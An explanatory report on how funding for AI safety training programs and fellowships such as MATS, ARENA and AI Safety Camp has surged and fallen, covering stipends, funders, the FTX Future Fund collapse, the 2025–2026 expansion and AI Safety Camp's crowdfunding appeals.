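# Boom-and-bust funding of AI safety training and fellowship programs

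## What are AI safety training programs, and who pays for them?

AI safety training programs are short courses, camps and fellowships that bring people into research and policy work on the dangers of advanced AI. They last from a few weeks to about five months. Participants range from undergraduates to engineers and scientists with long careers in other fields. Each group that goes through a program together is called a cohort.

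Participants seldom pay, and full-time fellowships give them a stipend for living expenses during the program. The programs therefore depend on grants and donations, which have surged at some times and run short at others. Here, a boom is a rise in available funding that changes how many people a program accepts, how much it pays them, or how many staff it employs. A bust is a fall in funding that forces cuts to any of these. A change in a funder's plans that affects none of them is neither a boom nor a bust.

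### The main kinds of program

AI Safety Camp, which is part-time and online, requires the least of a newcomer. For three months, participants work from home in small teams on projects that the organizers have approved in advance. A research lead, who need not be an established researcher, proposes each project and runs the team. The camp expects leads to put in at least ten hours a week; for the ninth edition, in early 2024, it asked team members for five. That edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, by the camp's count. While it was running, the organizers, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, in which they appealed for money to continue.

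An engineering bootcamp mainly teaches skills and includes little research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people to London for four to five weeks. They build and train a transformer (the type of neural network behind current chatbots), then study reinforcement learning and how to test models, and finish with a one-week project. Alumni often go on to the research fellowships.

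In a mentored fellowship, participants do research full time under someone who already works in the field. At MATS, fellows spend twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. They can then apply to extend their research for six to twelve months with funding of $7,680 a month, and more than 80 percent of applicants are accepted. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said the program was taking 100 fellows twice a year in late 2025 and hoped to reach 120 per cohort in 2026. That autumn MATS added a third yearly cohort.

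Other fellowships use different formats. At LASR Labs in London, participants work in teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic paper under a supervisor. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a Cambridge program that finds mentors for its fellows only after accepting them. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, in Berkeley, lasts longest and works hard to place fellows in jobs.

Governance fellowships do the same for people who want to work on policy. GovAI, a research organization, pairs each fellow with a supervisor for three months. Its current programs include the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* in London and the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* in Washington, which pays $21,000. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a total of 81 fellows for 2025, though the director's note at the front gives 74, and includes a plan to take about 100 in 2026. GovAI received 18,000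 applications in 2025, more than 200 for every place.

| Program | Latest or next cohort | Length | Paid to participant | Also provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | January–April 2026 | 3 months, part-time | Nothing guaranteed; $1,000–$1,500 when funds allow | – |
| ARENA | 5 October–6 November 2026 | 4–5 weeks | No stipend | Housing, food, travel |
| MATS | 19 January–10 April 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Housing, meals, travel, compute |
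| LASR Labs | 11 January–9 April 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | Food, office, flights |
| ERA | 18 January–26 March 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | ERA adds lodging, transport, meals in working hours |
| Constellation (Astra) | Constellation: September 2026–February 2027 | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Office, compute for empirical fellows |
| GovAI (London) | 18 January–9 April 2027 | 3 months | £12,000 | Weekday lunch, travel to London |

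The stipends are hard to compare because LASR participants pay London rent out of the £15,000, while MATS houses its fellows on top of their pay. The rates have also changed quickly. LASR Labs paid participants in the cohort that started in July 2026 £11,000 each, and MATS paid fellows in its autumn cohort $5,000 a month.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several recommenders to allocate money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It also makes quick early awards called speculation grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals entering the field. Manifund is a website where projects raise money publicly, and donors get their pledges back if a project misses its minimum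 funding. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, for example, Remmelt Ellen set a minimum of $20,000. AI companies have recently begun to fund fellowships too, and Constellation helps run some of them.

These sources differ greatly in size. Manifund also does regranting, which means giving budgets to chosen individuals who pick the projects. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* puts the total regranting budget since 2023 at $5.2 million. The same post mentions that Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $160 million, its largest ever in AI safety, to the research organization Resolution. LTFF grants to projects that began at AI Safety Camp ranged from $3,000 to $125,000, and most were under $30,000.

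Training programs tend to fall in between. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010. GovAI's funding in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, SFF, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and many small donors. Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" while asking the public for more money.

### What the money buys

Every program needs staff, and at AI Safety Camp their pay is nearly the whole budget. *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) lists what the organizers could do for the eleventh edition at four funding levels. With $15,000, they could not run a full program but could still help 10 projects. With $40,000 they would run 25 projects, with $70,000 they would add a third organizer and run 35, and with $300,000 they would run 40 and pay stipends. At the $40,000 level, AI Safety Camp planned to add about $21,000 left over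 from earlier camps and spend the entire $61,000 on two organizers' salaries of $30,500 each. There was no venue to rent, and participants would work unpaid.

A residential fellowship also pays staff, but many of its costs rise with each extra person, who needs a stipend, a bed, meals, flights, a desk, and some of a research manager's time. Compute, meaning the processing power and model access that experiments need, has become a large expense. MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute, two and a half times their stipend. Constellation budgets roughly $15,000 a month for compute for each empirical fellow at Astra, compared with a stipend of $8,400.

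Much of the time mentors give does not appear in a program's accounts. LASR's supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research, which already pay them. The hours they spend on fellows are often, in effect, a donation by the mentor or the employer. Programs try to limit how much time mentors must give. MATS handles the advertising, logistics and much of the selection, and its research managers take on part of the supervision. AI Safety Camp mostly avoids relying on such donations because it looks for thoughtful leads who might one day become well-known researchers, rather than people who already are.

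A funding shortfall therefore affects the programs differently. MATS saves most of a fellow's cost by taking one fewer, but the camp saves almost nothing by turning away a participant. In a bad year the camp loses an organizer instead, and according to its own price list, the third organizer accounted for ten projects.

### From grant to first day

Programs that start in January begin recruiting the summer before. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS closed applications on 6 September and tested applicants that month. Mentors reviewed and ranked them from October into November, and offers went out in early to mid-November for a start on 19 January. GovAI's process takes longer, with a July deadline, a paid work test in August, interviews in September, decisions in October and a start on 18 January. ERA closed its applications on 13 September and LASR a week later. Autumn cohorts recruit earlier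 in the year. Applications for the Astra cohort that began in September closed on 3 May, according to the forum announcement *Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026).

The grant has to come before most of this. MATS needs its mentors in place before applicants can rank them, and it needs to know roughly how many fellows it can afford before it makes offers, because each offer commits it to months of pay and housing. If a funder takes three months to decide, a program that wants a firm answer by early November must apply by early August, before it has seen most of its applicants.

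Now suppose the answer comes in mid-December instead. The offers have gone out, and people on the reserve list may well have gone elsewhere, since MATS, LASR, ERA and GovAI all start within about a week of one another and choose their fellows at around the same time. Programs also need the weeks before the first day to prepare. In Constellation's sample calendar for Astra, acceptances go out on 6 November and onboarding finishes on 31 December, and fellows from abroad may need visas. The late money can still pay for extensions or equipment, but extra places will mostly have to wait for the summer cohort, which at MATS begins on 1 June. The funder's delay of five or six weeks therefore delays the people who would have filled those places by more than four months.

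A late refusal from a funder is worse, because the program has already promised stipends it may not be able to pay and must draw on reserves, cut staff or withdraw offers.

A program that runs once a year has to wait a year for its next chance, which helps explain why AI Safety Camp raises money so early. Its organizers published their case for the eleventh edition on 23 December 2024, and that edition began in January 2026. They needed to know whether to look for other jobs in 2025. For the twelfth edition, Ellen's appeal was due to close on 6 March 2026, while the camp took team applications from 13 to 29 November, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

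### What one place costs

On the camp's price list, 25 projects cost $61,000. At the ninth edition's average of five people per project, that is roughly $490 for each of 125 participants. In late 2024 Kidd quoted $35,000 for each additional MATS scholar, about 72 times as much.

Much of that gap comes from the difference in hours. A camp team with one lead working ten hours a week and four members working five averages six hours a person, or about 78 hours over three months. The early 2025 MATS cohort ran for ten weeks, which is 400 hours at 40 hours a week. The camp costs a little over $6 per hour of participation and MATS about $88, so MATS costs about 14 times as much per hour, compared with 72 times as much per person.

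Living costs account for a good part of the remaining difference. The $490 doesn't cover food or housing, so participants pay for their own, usually while keeping up a job or a degree. Under the version of the eleventh edition that included stipends, $321,000 for 40 projects, a place would have cost about $1,600, or roughly $21 an hour. MATS costs about four times as much per hour, and the extra money gives a scholar a room, an office and a research manager. These are rough estimates, and they compare the camp's average cost with MATS's marginal cost, which excludes whatever MATS spends before adding an extra scholar. The camp's marginal cost is about $600 a person, based on another $30,000 to go from 25 projects to 35.

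Differences in seniority are harder to price. MATS offers access to established researchers, while the camp gives beginners a chance to lead. Tristan Williams, a former research lead, wrote under the camp's fundraising appeal that he probably lacked the experience to run a project at SPAR, another part-time program, and that the camp had judged him largely on his idea. Some people also go through several programs in turn. Chris Leong joined the camp in 2020, returned later to lead a project, and appears in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, with ARENA also on his record. He thought the camp might have helped him get the ERA place, though he could not say how much. For someone like him, cheap and expensive programs are stages of the same training, and a donor can't tell from the cost per head which stage to fund.

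MATS's latest published figure is $40,800 for each additional fellow, which Kidd gave on 21 November 2025 in the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*. That is probably too low now, because MATS has since raised what it offers each fellow. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, and for summer 2027 it offers $19,200 and $24,000. The 2027 amounts total $43,200 before housing and meals, so the cost of an additional fellow must be well above the published figure unless fellows leave much of their compute unspent.

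## When did the money surge, and when did it fall?

Money for AI safety training rose quickly in 2021 and 2022. The one sudden loss came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund. For about two years after that, some programs struggled while others had little trouble. Money is now rising much faster than it did in 2021 and 2022.

| Period | The money | Training |
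|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Small grants | AI Safety Camp runs two editions on very little |
| 2021–October 2022 | Open Philanthropy starts funding MATS; the FTX Future Fund opens | MATS recruits its first cohorts; the Future Fund backs at least four programs |
| November 2022–2023 | FTX fails; Open Philanthropy pauses most new grants of this kind | The camp freezes $255,000; MATS gets $1.5 million for its third cohort |
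| 2024–early 2025 | Open Philanthropy leaves some communities; competition for SFF money grows | The camp gets no main SFF grant; ARENA gets $1 million |
| 2025–December 2026 | Coefficient Giving doubles its AI safety giving, then plans to nearly triple it | MATS moves to three cohorts a year; the LTFF closes |

### Small grants, 2018 to 2020

When AI Safety Camp started, the whole field probably spent less in a year than Coefficient Giving now commits in two weeks. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives early estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. These can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first covered all AI safety spending and the second covered only money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum.

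Little of this reached the camp. Ellen considered its third and fourth editions the worst it had run, and both had what he called a shoestring budget. He was burned out during the third, which the organizers held in rooms in a Spanish hotel, and they had to move the fourth online quickly when the pandemic began.

### The surge of 2021 and 2022

Funding for AI safety training was already growing before the Future Fund was publicly known. In 2021, AI Safety Camp received $85,000 from the LTFF and $35,000 from SFP, a smaller program related to SFF. Open Philanthropy supported MATS that November and in April 2022 gave it another $1,008,127 for its second cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*.

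The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. Fortune (2022) reported that its staff planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in the first year. Even the lower figure was more than double the 2019 estimate for AI safety, although the fund also supported work on pandemics, economic growth and much else. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million.

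The fund gave money away in two unusual ways. It held an open call for three weeks, received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69. It also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they found themselves. Staff usually approved a regrantor's choice within 72 hours. Of the 76 AI grants, 60 came through regrantors, so knowing a regrantor mattered a lot. Several of the AI grants went to individuals for three to six months of AI safety research, in amounts from $28,500 to $50,000, which was enough for someone new to the field to live on without getting into a fellowship.

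At least four training efforts also held Future Fund money:

- ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students, had $490,000.
- AI Safety Camp had $290,000, for its two directors' salaries and the costs of an in-person camp.
- AI Safety Support, which offered coaching, events and research training, had $200,000.
- A six-week summer residency in Berkeley had $60,000.

Together these grants total $1.04 million, less than 1 percent of what the fund had awarded by June. The fund did not publish every grant, so the true total may be higher. Open Philanthropy gave MATS alone about $2.5 million in 2022, through grants in April and November. The Future Fund mattered to training, but on the published figures it was never the main funder.

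### The collapse of the Future Fund

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In a letter that Longterm Wiki preserves, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

Fortune reported that the fund had given $160 million as of 1 September. The EA Forum (2022), effective altruism's main discussion site, puts the total at around $100 million, and another figure from that autumn was $90 million. These figures probably count different things. The $160 million is what the fund had awarded, and many of the larger grants were due in instalments over several years. The lower figures look like money already paid out. If so, the fund left $60–70 million in promised grants unpaid. Some people reached $190 million by adding about $30 million in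 regrants to the $160 million, but this probably counts the regrants twice, because the fund's June total had already included them.

Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the unpaid money was for training. The clearest individual case involves a university rather than a training program. Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover his fees and living costs. The money never came and he had to leave, according to CryptoRank's *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy*, which draws on Reuters reporting. University-linked projects had been due more than $13 million.

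People who had already received their grants risked having to return them. Under US bankruptcy law, those winding up an insolvent company can try to recover, or "claw back", gifts it made in the two years before it filed, even from recipients who knew nothing of any wrongdoing. The Future Fund was nine months old, so all its payments fell inside that window. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes grantees who had no funding, others who feared they would have to repay it, and others with an ethical dilemma. A trainee who has spent a stipend on rent can't easily repay it, and a program that sets its grant aside in case of a clawback can't use that money to pay anyone.

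AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 it had already received, in case of a claim, and in June 2023 it had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers. The frozen money would have paid for four editions at the camp's later price of $61,000 for 25 projects. The freeze is the best-documented harm the collapse did to a training program.

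### The emergency call

Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, was also cutting back. It had just paused most new grants in its longtermist areas, which covered work on humanity's long-run future, including AI safety. It still honored existing commitments and considered urgent requests, as well as funding that core grantees needed to avoid costly disruption.

Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. It would consider grantees who had never received their money and those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It warned the second group not to count on funding, because it had not yet decided how to handle their requests.

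Open Philanthropy records that individuals who needed help with a career transition eventually received $753,162 through this call. The full rescue was larger, because grants to organizations are listed separately. The camp applied in early 2023 for money to replace its FTX funds but did not get it, and its organizers knew of at least one other group in the same position. Other emergency offers were much smaller. The organization Nonlinear offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 per grantee, and one microgrant round for AI safety had $6,000 in total.

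MATS apparently avoided the bust that hit the camp. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records that Open Philanthropy gave $1,538,000 in November for MATS's third cohort. The grant went through AI Safety Support, one of the groups that had held Future Fund money.

### Tight for some, 2023 to early 2025

Shares in Meta, the source of much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, so the loss may well have made Open Philanthropy more careful. Its effect is hard to separate from that of FTX's collapse, because the two happened within months of each other. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022.

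*Historical EA funding data* (2025) finds a steady decline in effective altruist grantmaking after 2022, but that total includes global health and animal welfare, so it doesn't by itself show that AI safety funding fell. One reader calculated from the same data that money for long-term and existential risks fell 13 percent between 2022 and 2024, while another thought global health accounted for the whole decline. Some areas within AI safety grew. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, the first full year after FTX collapsed.

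In 2024 Open Philanthropy reportedly stopped funding the rationalist community, a loose network around the website LessWrong, many of whose members work on AI risk. The evidence for how this affected training is second-hand. AI Safety Camp applied to SFF for its tenth edition and got $30,000 in speculation grants but no main grant. It passed on feedback to donors that about 100 projects had swamped SFF and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy withdrew.

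SFF's annual total rose that year from $33 million to $41 million. If the feedback was right, projects that had lost Open Philanthropy's support turned to SFF and crowded out others. The camp had never had a grant from Open Philanthropy, but it would still have lost out because Open Philanthropy stopped funding other projects. This is plausible, but it rests on a single explanation given to one applicant.

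Open Philanthropy was still paying for training. It supported the ARENA bootcamp in July 2024 and again in January 2025, the second time with £845,790 (about $1.04 million), according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. The second grant was the same size as the Future Fund's four known training grants combined.

### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

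The current surge is far larger than the first. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The figures for its commitments since 2024 come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the other figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

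| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| SFF, all grants | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| LTFF | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1.2 | Closed in August |

Training programs have received a share of this money. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and placed around 120 fellows with 100 mentors, according to an analysis of MATS's selection process (2026). It then ran its extra autumn cohort. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 to spend over three years. BlueDot has since become a funder itself, and by 1 November 2026 it had made 95 grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, worth $5.65 million in total, or about $59,000 each. In September, Coefficient handed over its program for people changing careers to BlueDot.

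But most of the new money isn't obviously for training. Coefficient's three largest named recipients this year are research organizations: Resolution ($160 million), Redwood Research (more than $70 million) and Epoch AI ($68 million). That is almost $300 million, some of it for use over two or three years. Research organizations help training programs by employing mentors and hiring graduates, but a tripling of Coefficient's budget doesn't mean three times as many fellowship places.

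Not every source of support has grown. The LTFF gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the program. In November 2022, people had recommended that fellowship to those who lost Future Fund money.

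Money can also arrive late, even during a boom. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. By then ERA, LASR and MATS had all stopped taking applications for their winter cohorts. The head of the company that runs SFF's process acknowledged delays. Coefficient has begun to say that it is limited by staff time. According to the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire at Coefficient is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year.

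### How good are the totals?

Funding from all the funders in Manifund's bulletin totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Funding did rise, but both totals are imprecise. Some of the 2026 figures are targets, and $250 million of that year's total is a guess at what the OpenAI Foundation will give. Two funders, the Astralis Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund, have no 2025 figure. The totals also count some money twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants with it, and they leave out most government money.

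The best source for earlier years is Trace, a database that Manifund (2026) compiles from grant lists and tax filings. An AI system assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund fills gaps with its own estimates where funders don't report. Trace held $2.8 billion of AI safety grants when it launched in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Some of that increase was new giving, but the database is still growing too fast to support fine comparisons between years. The LTFF's public records are also missing about 123 grants.

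There is no reliable yearly count of training programs or places either, and funding would be a poor substitute for one because a program can grow while it is running out of money. AI Safety Camp's first eight editions had 251 participants in total, an average of 31. The ninth, in early 2024, had 130 or 150 (the organizers have given both figures), although the camp was running out of money and the organizers worked unpaid.

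### Is it a cycle?

A true cycle would need a recurring cause. For example, wealthy donors might give more when technology shares rose, allowing programs to expand, and pull back when shares fell. The events of 2022 partly fit this pattern, since technology shares fell that year and falling cryptocurrency prices helped expose the shortfall in FTX's accounts. But fraud, which doesn't recur at regular intervals, turned a bad year into a sudden default. The 2024 withdrawal doesn't fit at all, because Open Philanthropy still had plenty of money and chose to spend it on other things.

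Coefficient gives two main reasons for the present expansion. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they want organizations to be ready for a wave of new donors they expect. Their view of when AI will arrive could change in either direction. The new donations depend partly on wealth from AI companies, so a fall in those companies' value could hurt training programs much as happened in 2022. Funding would then look more like a cycle, but that hasn't happened yet.

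The funding changes so far are better described as a run of separate shocks, though they all involve money from very few people. SFF's total nearly doubled in 2026, but $29 million of its main round came from Moskovitz, who had not funded an SFF round before. Tallinn gave $34 million, about what SFF had given in total in 2025. Lightcone Commons, a new grant process that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, also relies on Tallinn and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, but that was only about a fifth of its giving across all causes. A program with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons may therefore seem to have three funders even though much of its money comes from two people.

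Programs that depend on the same few donors don't always suffer at the same time. Open Philanthropy was funding MATS in the month FTX failed, and ARENA in the year it stopped funding the rationalists. The camp lost out both times, and Ellen's description of its finances is the closest anyone comes to describing a cycle. "Some years we had to go by on little money," he wrote, and in others a large grant would suddenly arrive. The camp has also largely missed the present boom. In early 2026, it was asking the public for at least $20,000, while Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion that year.

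## How did AI Safety Camp come close to closing, and how did it keep running?

AI Safety Camp nearly closed in early 2024 because it had money for its participants but none for its organizers. A public appeal on Manifund kept it going, and the organizers have made a new appeal for each edition since. By November 2026, the three campaigns had raised $153,938, about three-fifths of the $255,000 the camp froze after FTX collapsed. Five gifts account for two-thirds of the money raised.

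The table gives the money raised in the run-up to each edition, some of which the organizers kept for later.

| Edition | Money raised | Source | Projects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–8th (2018–2023) | Includes $120,000 in 2021 and $290,000 in 2022 | LTFF and SFP in 2021; FTX Future Fund in 2022 | 74 | 251 |
| 9th (2024) | $99,000 | SFF, for stipends only | 26 | 130–159 |
| 10th (2025) | $103,000 | Manifund $65,500; SFF $30,000; other donors $7,500 | 32 | – |
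| 11th (2026) | About $175,000 | SFF $110,000; Manifund $45,185; other donors $20,000 | 27 | – |
| 12th (due 2027) | About $80,000 | Manifund $40,290; the rest from SFF matching | – | – |

### The first eight editions

Figures for the earliest editions are scarce. The camp began in 2018, and by 2020 it had run its third and fourth editions on the small budgets already described. Funding recovered in 2021, when the camp received enough to pay two people for more than eight months at $7,000 a month each, the rate the organizers later budgeted for themselves. Ellen wrote in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that stable money lets an organizer plan ahead instead of "organising on the fly".

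Funders had been doubtful from the start. Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant and repeat donor, discussed the camp's history with Linsefors and got the impression that most people had advised against the first edition. They thought AI safety didn't need training programs, which hardly existed then.

The Future Fund's $290,000 in 2022 was more than double the previous year's funding and should have ended worries about salaries for some time, but the freeze prevented that. According to Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organizers still had $99,000 from SFF when they were preparing the ninth edition. That would have more than covered two organizers' pay for a basic edition, which they put at $56,000, but SFF had given the money for participants' stipends. Linsefors and Ellen therefore ran the edition without pay.

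They also blamed themselves for spending too little time getting to know funders and explaining their views, though some funders doubted the camp's quality too.

### The appeal of January 2024

In December 2023 the organizers published a funding case with two budgets for a tenth edition. The smaller budget, $58,000, would pay two organizers for four months each and cover $2,000 of software. It would get the projects started but leave the teams without continuous support, and it allowed no time for evaluating or improving the camp. The larger budget, $313,000, would pay three organizers for six months each and provide $185,000 in stipends.

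The first response was small. One former participant, by then at Apollo Research, gave €5,000 because it "seemed insane" that nobody was funding the camp. Five other people pledged a total of $7,000 on Manifund. So AI Safety Camp published a blunter appeal on 24 January 2024. Its ninth edition was already under way, with 130 participants working on 26 projects.

Linsefors and Ellen wrote that they had no savings left to live on while they worked unpaid. They said they would not run a tenth edition without funding, and that the camp would probably end if they moved on to other jobs. They had $7,000 but would lose it unless they raised another $21,000 to reach a minimum of $28,000.

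The organizers thought they might manage a minimal edition with $28,000, which was less than the smaller of the two budgets and equal to two months' pay for each of two organizers. They would help the research leads for the first two and a half months, and the leads would then continue on their own.

The organizers believed the main obstacle to donations was that too few people knew about the camp's finances. Most people they told were surprised, so they asked readers to spread the word as well as to give.

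### How the minimum worked

A campaign on Manifund goes through these steps:

1. The organizer sets a minimum, a larger goal and a closing date.
2. Donors pledge money toward the total.
3. To qualify, the project must reach its minimum, the organizer must sign a grant agreement, and Manifund must approve the project.
4. Once it qualifies, the pledges become donations and the organizer can withdraw them. Later gifts, however small, go straight to the project.
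5. If the closing date passes with the project still short, every donor gets the money back.

The minimum protects donors from giving to a camp that closes anyway, such as one that needs $28,000 but raises only $3,000. During the 2025 campaign, a donor named Jason explained that he was puzzled that larger donors weren't interested, but he offered $500 because the camp would receive it only if other people offered about 30 times as much, in which case his doubts would matter less.

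The organizers carry the risk instead. On 24 January the camp had $7,000 in pledges but could spend none of it unless others pledged another $21,000 before the deadline. If the campaign fell short, the camp would get nothing, even if pledges were still coming in. Such a campaign also needs someone to pledge first. Isaak Freeman, an early donor, wrote that he had not evaluated the camp in depth but thought it deserved a seed grant, and Ellen thanked him for "daring to be a first mover".

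This campaign ran short of time, so the organizers asked Manifund's staff to extend the deadline by two weeks, and the staff agreed. A year later, Ellen wrote that the organizers had asked "in order to not get cancelled". His account is the only one, but it suggests that the tenth edition depended on the extension.

The campaign then raised well over its minimum. Ellen's transaction history on Manifund lists 17 gifts, from $10 to $15,000, before his first withdrawal, which was for exactly their total of $48,257. Two of the gifts were for $15,000 each. The other 15 came to $18,257, so without at least one of the two large gifts, the campaign would have missed its minimum and the camp would have received nothing.

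Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, praised the organizers for drawing donations from many people rather than one established funder. The small donors supplied more than a third of the first $48,257, but they could not have saved the camp by themselves.

### Paying for the tenth edition

AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (April 2024) reported that the camp had raised just enough to pay its two organizers for one more edition. Seven more donations on Manifund brought the total to $57,367, just short of the smaller budget of $58,000. The money for stipends had nearly run out. The announcement also listed 159 participants for the ninth edition, the highest of the organizers' three figures, and two staff, the fewest the camp had ever had.

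The organizers needed the money months before the projects began. Planning for an edition starts in August. Research leads apply in September, and the organizers spend October helping them improve their proposals. Team members apply in November, the leads interview them in December, and the projects run from mid-January to mid-April. An edition therefore occupies the organizers on and off for about nine months, although the smaller budget covered only four months of pay for each of them.

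In mid-2024, Ellen announced that the organizers had "found funds" to cover back pay for the ninth edition and salaries for the tenth, with some left over for stipends in low-income countries and a third organizer on a trial basis. He did not name the source.

This money seems to have mattered more than the appeal. In December 2024 the organizers listed income of $103,000 for the previous twelve months. But Ellen's final report on the tenth edition lists spending of $189,000, made up of $110,000 for three organizers, $76,000 for stipends, $2,000 for team reimbursements and $1,000 for software. The camp spent $86,000 more than its listed income and still expected to have at least $21,000 left from past editions.

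The most likely explanation is the money the organizers found in mid-2024. They may have released some of the frozen FTX funds, though that is a guess. Either way, the donors of early 2024 paid enough to keep two people from taking other jobs until more money arrived, but not enough to fund the whole tenth edition. Ellen described it similarly, thanking the donors for "the mental and financial space to start preparing".

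Despite the shortage, the tenth edition drew 405 applications, 65 percent more than the ninth, and the organizers ran 32 projects. When that edition started in January 2025, they were already raising money for the next one.

### The appeal for the eleventh edition

The organizers published their new case in December 2024. Ellen, posting as Remmelt (2025), repeated it on 21 January in *We don't want to post again*, a title that alluded to the previous year's warning. The price list ran from $15,000 for informal help to a few projects to $300,000 for an edition with stipends. In between were $40,000 for a full edition of 25 and $70,000 for a third organizer.

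At the lowest level, the camp would use its savings to top up the pay of Ellen and his fellow organizer Robert Kralisch to $18,000 each, so that they could stay available until grants recovered. The third organizer would start on trial and help Kralisch assess technical proposals, because Linsefors was taking a break from organizing.

John Salter, a reader, skeptically questioned the jump from $70,000 to $300,000. He suspected that stipends might account for more than 80 percent of the cost and less than 20 percent of the benefit. Linsefors calculated their share of the cost at 76 percent, but neither she nor anyone else has a figure for their share of the benefit.

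The campaign's minimum was apparently $15,000, 30 times Jason's offer of $500. The first 17 gifts in Ellen's transaction history, the largest of them $4,000, total $7,980, about half the minimum. The next gift, $12,020, brought the total to exactly $20,000. Another $20,000 gift then brought it to exactly $40,000, the price of a full edition. The history doesn't include the donors' names, and the same person may have made both gifts, but whoever gave the money had evidently seen the camp's listed prices.

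Later gifts brought the total to $45,185. This was enough for the second funding level but far short of the fourth. Kralisch then assessed 31 proposals and accepted 19, and Ellen expected to have 10 projects on slowing or stopping AI development. The camp took team applications until 23 November 2025 (AI Safety Camp, 2025). Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* puts the final number of projects at 27, two more than the organizers had promised for the money.

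### A larger grant, with conditions

By then SFF had offered far more than it had given the year before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $200,000 for the camp. SFF had already paid $20,000 of this as a speculation grant. Another $70,000 came without a matching requirement, and the remaining $110,000 was a matching pledge, which the camp could collect only by raising the same amount from others.

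The whole recommendation came from the Freedom track, one of SFF's three panels. The six-member main panel and the third panel recommended nothing for the camp. The Freedom track had three members, one of them anonymous. The other two already knew the camp. The organizers had quoted praise from one of them, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in their appeals, and the other, Nell Watson, had credited the camp with supporting her own projects over several editions. SFF does not publish how each member judged an application, but the camp received $200,000 because a few evaluators valued it highly, and a different set of evaluators might have given it nothing.

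SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly so that the organizations it supports would depend on it less. Applicants who chose to take some of their money in this form got a higher score, because SFF's method counted the outside donations that the pledge would attract. An applicant could therefore win a larger award by accepting the risk of not collecting all of it.

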